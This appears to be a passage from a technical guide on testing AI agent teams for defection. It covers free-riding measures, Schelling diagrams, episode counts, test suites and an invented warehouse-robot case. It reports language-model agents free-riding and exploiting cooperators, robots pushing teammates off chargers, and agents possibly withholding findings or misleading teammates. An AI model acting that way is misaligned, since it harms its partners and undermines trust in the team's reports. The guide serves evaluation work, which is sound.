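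Along with the win rate, a designer should report harm per episode, the actor's average gain, and the victim's average loss. The report should also include the largest loss, because an average can hide one severe loss among many small ones. Finally, it should show how much the team's result changes when an unfamiliar agent replaces one member, measured separately for each position. If a team delivers 200 parcels a day with its usual member and 190 with an unfamiliar agent, the change is −10.

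Free-riding needs a measure of its own. Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners:

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²)

Here s is each agent's share of the cleaning. The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all of it. This number fell over repeated games for nearly every model, which could mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour. Total cleaning helped to distinguish the two. Groups of Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earning about as much as before. Groups of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

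### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram shows whether a situation rewards defection. It plots what an agent earns by cooperating and what it earns by defecting, for each number of other agents that cooperate. The table gives the values to plot for an invented case in which each of five aircraft either waits for a clear shot or shoots through its teammates.

| Other aircraft that wait | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
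|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earned by waiting** | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| **Earned by shooting through teammates** | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |

On a graph, the payoffs for shooting and waiting are two parallel lines, with shooting always 2 points higher. Each aircraft therefore earns more by shooting, whatever the others do, but all five earn 6 each if everyone waits and only 2 each if everyone shoots. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the minimum viable coalition as the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than they would if everybody defected. Here it is three, because three waiting aircraft earn 3 each, which is more than 2, while two earn only 1.5 each.

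The diagram also shows how much sharing would remove the incentive to shoot. An aircraft that switches from waiting to shooting gains 2 points. The switch moves each of the other four aircraft one column to the left, so they lose 1.5 points each, or 6 in total. The harm ratio is therefore 3, and a sharing weight above 0.71 makes waiting the better choice.

In some games, whether an agent does better by cooperating or defecting depends on what the others do. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) gives two examples. In a stag hunt, hunting hares brings a safe reward, while hunting a stag brings more if somebody joins in and nothing if nobody does. Agents in this game need confidence in their partners more than they need a new reward. In a snowdrift game, an agent does best to clear the snow if nobody else will, and to leave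 it if somebody else will. Assigning the job to one agent may be enough.

Drawing a diagram for a complex game requires the designer to fix some agents as cooperators and others as defectors, then measure what each earns. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) did this for a six-player version of the stag hunt. With three cooperators already present, a newcomer earned more by cooperating (about 800 points) than by defecting (490).

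Guo and colleagues made cooperators by telling GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the whole group, and defectors by telling them to care only about their own score. They tried every mix from no cooperators to five. In the harvesting game, an agent scored higher by defecting, however many others cooperated. In the river game, an agent scored higher by exploiting four cooperators than by joining them, but a lone cleaner scored higher than an agent in a group where everyone was selfish.

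These payoffs depend on how skilfully the chosen agents cooperate and defect, so the designer should redraw the diagram when the agents improve. The designer can use the diagram to see whether an agent would gain by defecting, and the log to see whether agents actually defect.

### How many episodes are enough

A team that never defects in testing may still defect in use. If the true defection rate is p per episode, the chance of seeing no defection in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n.

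| Episodes without defection | Highest plausible rate | Defections in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 30 |

The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. If one episode in 50 offers a temptation to defect, 1,000 episodes contain about 20. Agents that resist all 20 could still give in to as many as 14% of temptations in general. In a new setting where half the jobs offer a temptation, such a team could defect in up to 7% of jobs.

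Comparing two versions of a team also takes many episodes. A designer needs about 2,300 episodes with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the defection rate from 2% to 1%.

Copies of one model acting in the same context are not independent trials, because the same network reading the same text has the same probability of each reply. Repeated runs estimate how often the model defects in that context, but reveal almost nothing about others. If a designer runs m episodes in each context, and results within a context have a correlation of ρ, then n episodes are worth only

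n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten contexts, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 episodes are worth about 20. Five copies in one episode do not make five trials either, since whatever leads one to defect will often lead the others to do the same.

A large number of test games can be misleading. Hawili and colleagues tested a language-model team on eight fixed positions, playing each one 256 times, and the team won none of the 2,048 games. But the model always chose its most likely reply, and the scripted opponents always responded in the same way, so apart from small variations in the software, the test may have contained little more than eight different games.

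The designer has to vary the tasks, wording, starting positions and teammates, because repeating the same test is not enough. To find out whether a training method is safe, the designer also has to test several separately trained teams. Guo and colleagues used three sets of hidden rules for each condition and ran five games with each set. Their agents carried notes from one game to the next, so the fifteen games in each condition gave only three independent samples, which is too few to compare models precisely.

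### What current test suites measure

*Melting Pot* is a widely used set of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. The agents under test outnumber the strangers in some scenarios and are outnumbered in others. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, so they can raise it by exploiting the strangers. In one scenario, a stranger keeps giving away valuable tokens, and the researchers note that the other agents need not reciprocate. The researchers suggest the strangers' reward as a secondary measure, and a designer looking for defection should always report it.

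Some games in the *Melting Pot* suite let agents stun one another or use up a common resource, but players in its Paintball games, who belong to a red or a blue team, cannot hit their teammates. *OpenSocialJax* extends two of the suite's games. It adds measures of free-riding and lets agents in the harvesting game stun each other for 12 steps. In one record that Guo and colleagues printed, other agents had hit one agent three times in the first 40 steps. Their main results cover earnings and resources, but a test of friendly fire would also have to count such hits.

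*MARL-BattleGrounds*, released in October 2026, cannot test friendly fire with weapons, because its damaging abilities work only on enemies. Its detailed records make it more useful for studying wasted help and poor coordination. But a team can get good results even when its members are poor partners. An expert player won two of three games alongside four trained agents, yet gave them the lowest possible rating for trust.

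AI companies test teams of language models too, and publish some results in system cards. dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025), an engineer's blog, describes one example from the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a search test in which Opus directed other Claude models. According to jc-aiwiki.pages.dev, Mythos 5 later scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as part of a team on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The team found more answers, but the scores don't measure whether an agent withheld a finding or misled another. The fight over shared files described in the Mythos 5 card did not occur in a planned test of teamwork.

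Official guidance covers testing in general more thoroughly than defection. For agents under one organisation, Reid and colleagues concentrate on misunderstandings and errors that spread from agent to agent, and they introduce conflicting incentives when several organisations are involved. But agents that belong to one company can also have conflicting incentives, so the team's designers should add tests in which an agent gains by betraying its teammates. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between today's simplified tests and real use, which is a good reason to keep logging after the team starts work.

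### An invented case

Suppose a designer trains five warehouse robots with a sharing weight of 0.5. Each earns a point for every parcel it delivers, and an episode is one working day. In 1,000 varied episodes, the team meets its daily target 96% of the time, but robots sometimes push each other off a charger or collide in the aisles. The designer replays these logged events with waiting as the default action, then trains three new teams with the old reward and three with full team reward.

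| | Pushes off a charger | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Events per 1,000 episodes | 120 | 40 |
| Actor's average gain, in parcels | 2 | −0.5 |
| Victim's average loss, in parcels | 5 | 1 |
| Events per 1,000 episodes after retraining, old reward | 115 | 43 |
| Events per 1,000 episodes after retraining, full team reward | 8 | 41 |

The collisions are probably accidents, since both robots lose parcels and the collisions don't depend on the reward. Better sensors or a lower speed limit in the aisles should reduce them. The pushes are probably defection. A victim loses 2.5 parcels for each one the actor gains, which is below the break-even ratio of 6 at a weight of 0.5, so pushing increases the actor's reward. When the designer replays the pushes with a free charger nearby, the robots nearly always use it instead of pushing.

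To keep the learning signal clear, the designer raises the weight to 0.85 instead of 1, which lowers the break-even ratio to 1.9. Pushes almost disappear in ordinary episodes. The designer then tests 1,000 varied days on which one charger has failed. On these days, a robot that pushes another gains 4 parcels and its victim loses 6. That ratio of 1.5 is below the break-even ratio, and the robots push each other on 210 of the days.

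Raising the weight further would help, but the designer instead programs the robots never to push one that is charging. They might still defect by blocking the way to the charger, so the designer tests the team on another 1,000 days with a failed charger and checks for this too. No robot blocks the way, so the plausible rate of blocking on such days is below 0.3%. The designer then replaces one robot with another from a separate training run. Deliveries fall from 200 parcels a day to 197, and the designer finds no new kind of harm in the log. On ordinary days, every version of the team met its target 96% or 97% of the time, so the designer could not have detected the pushing from the win rate.
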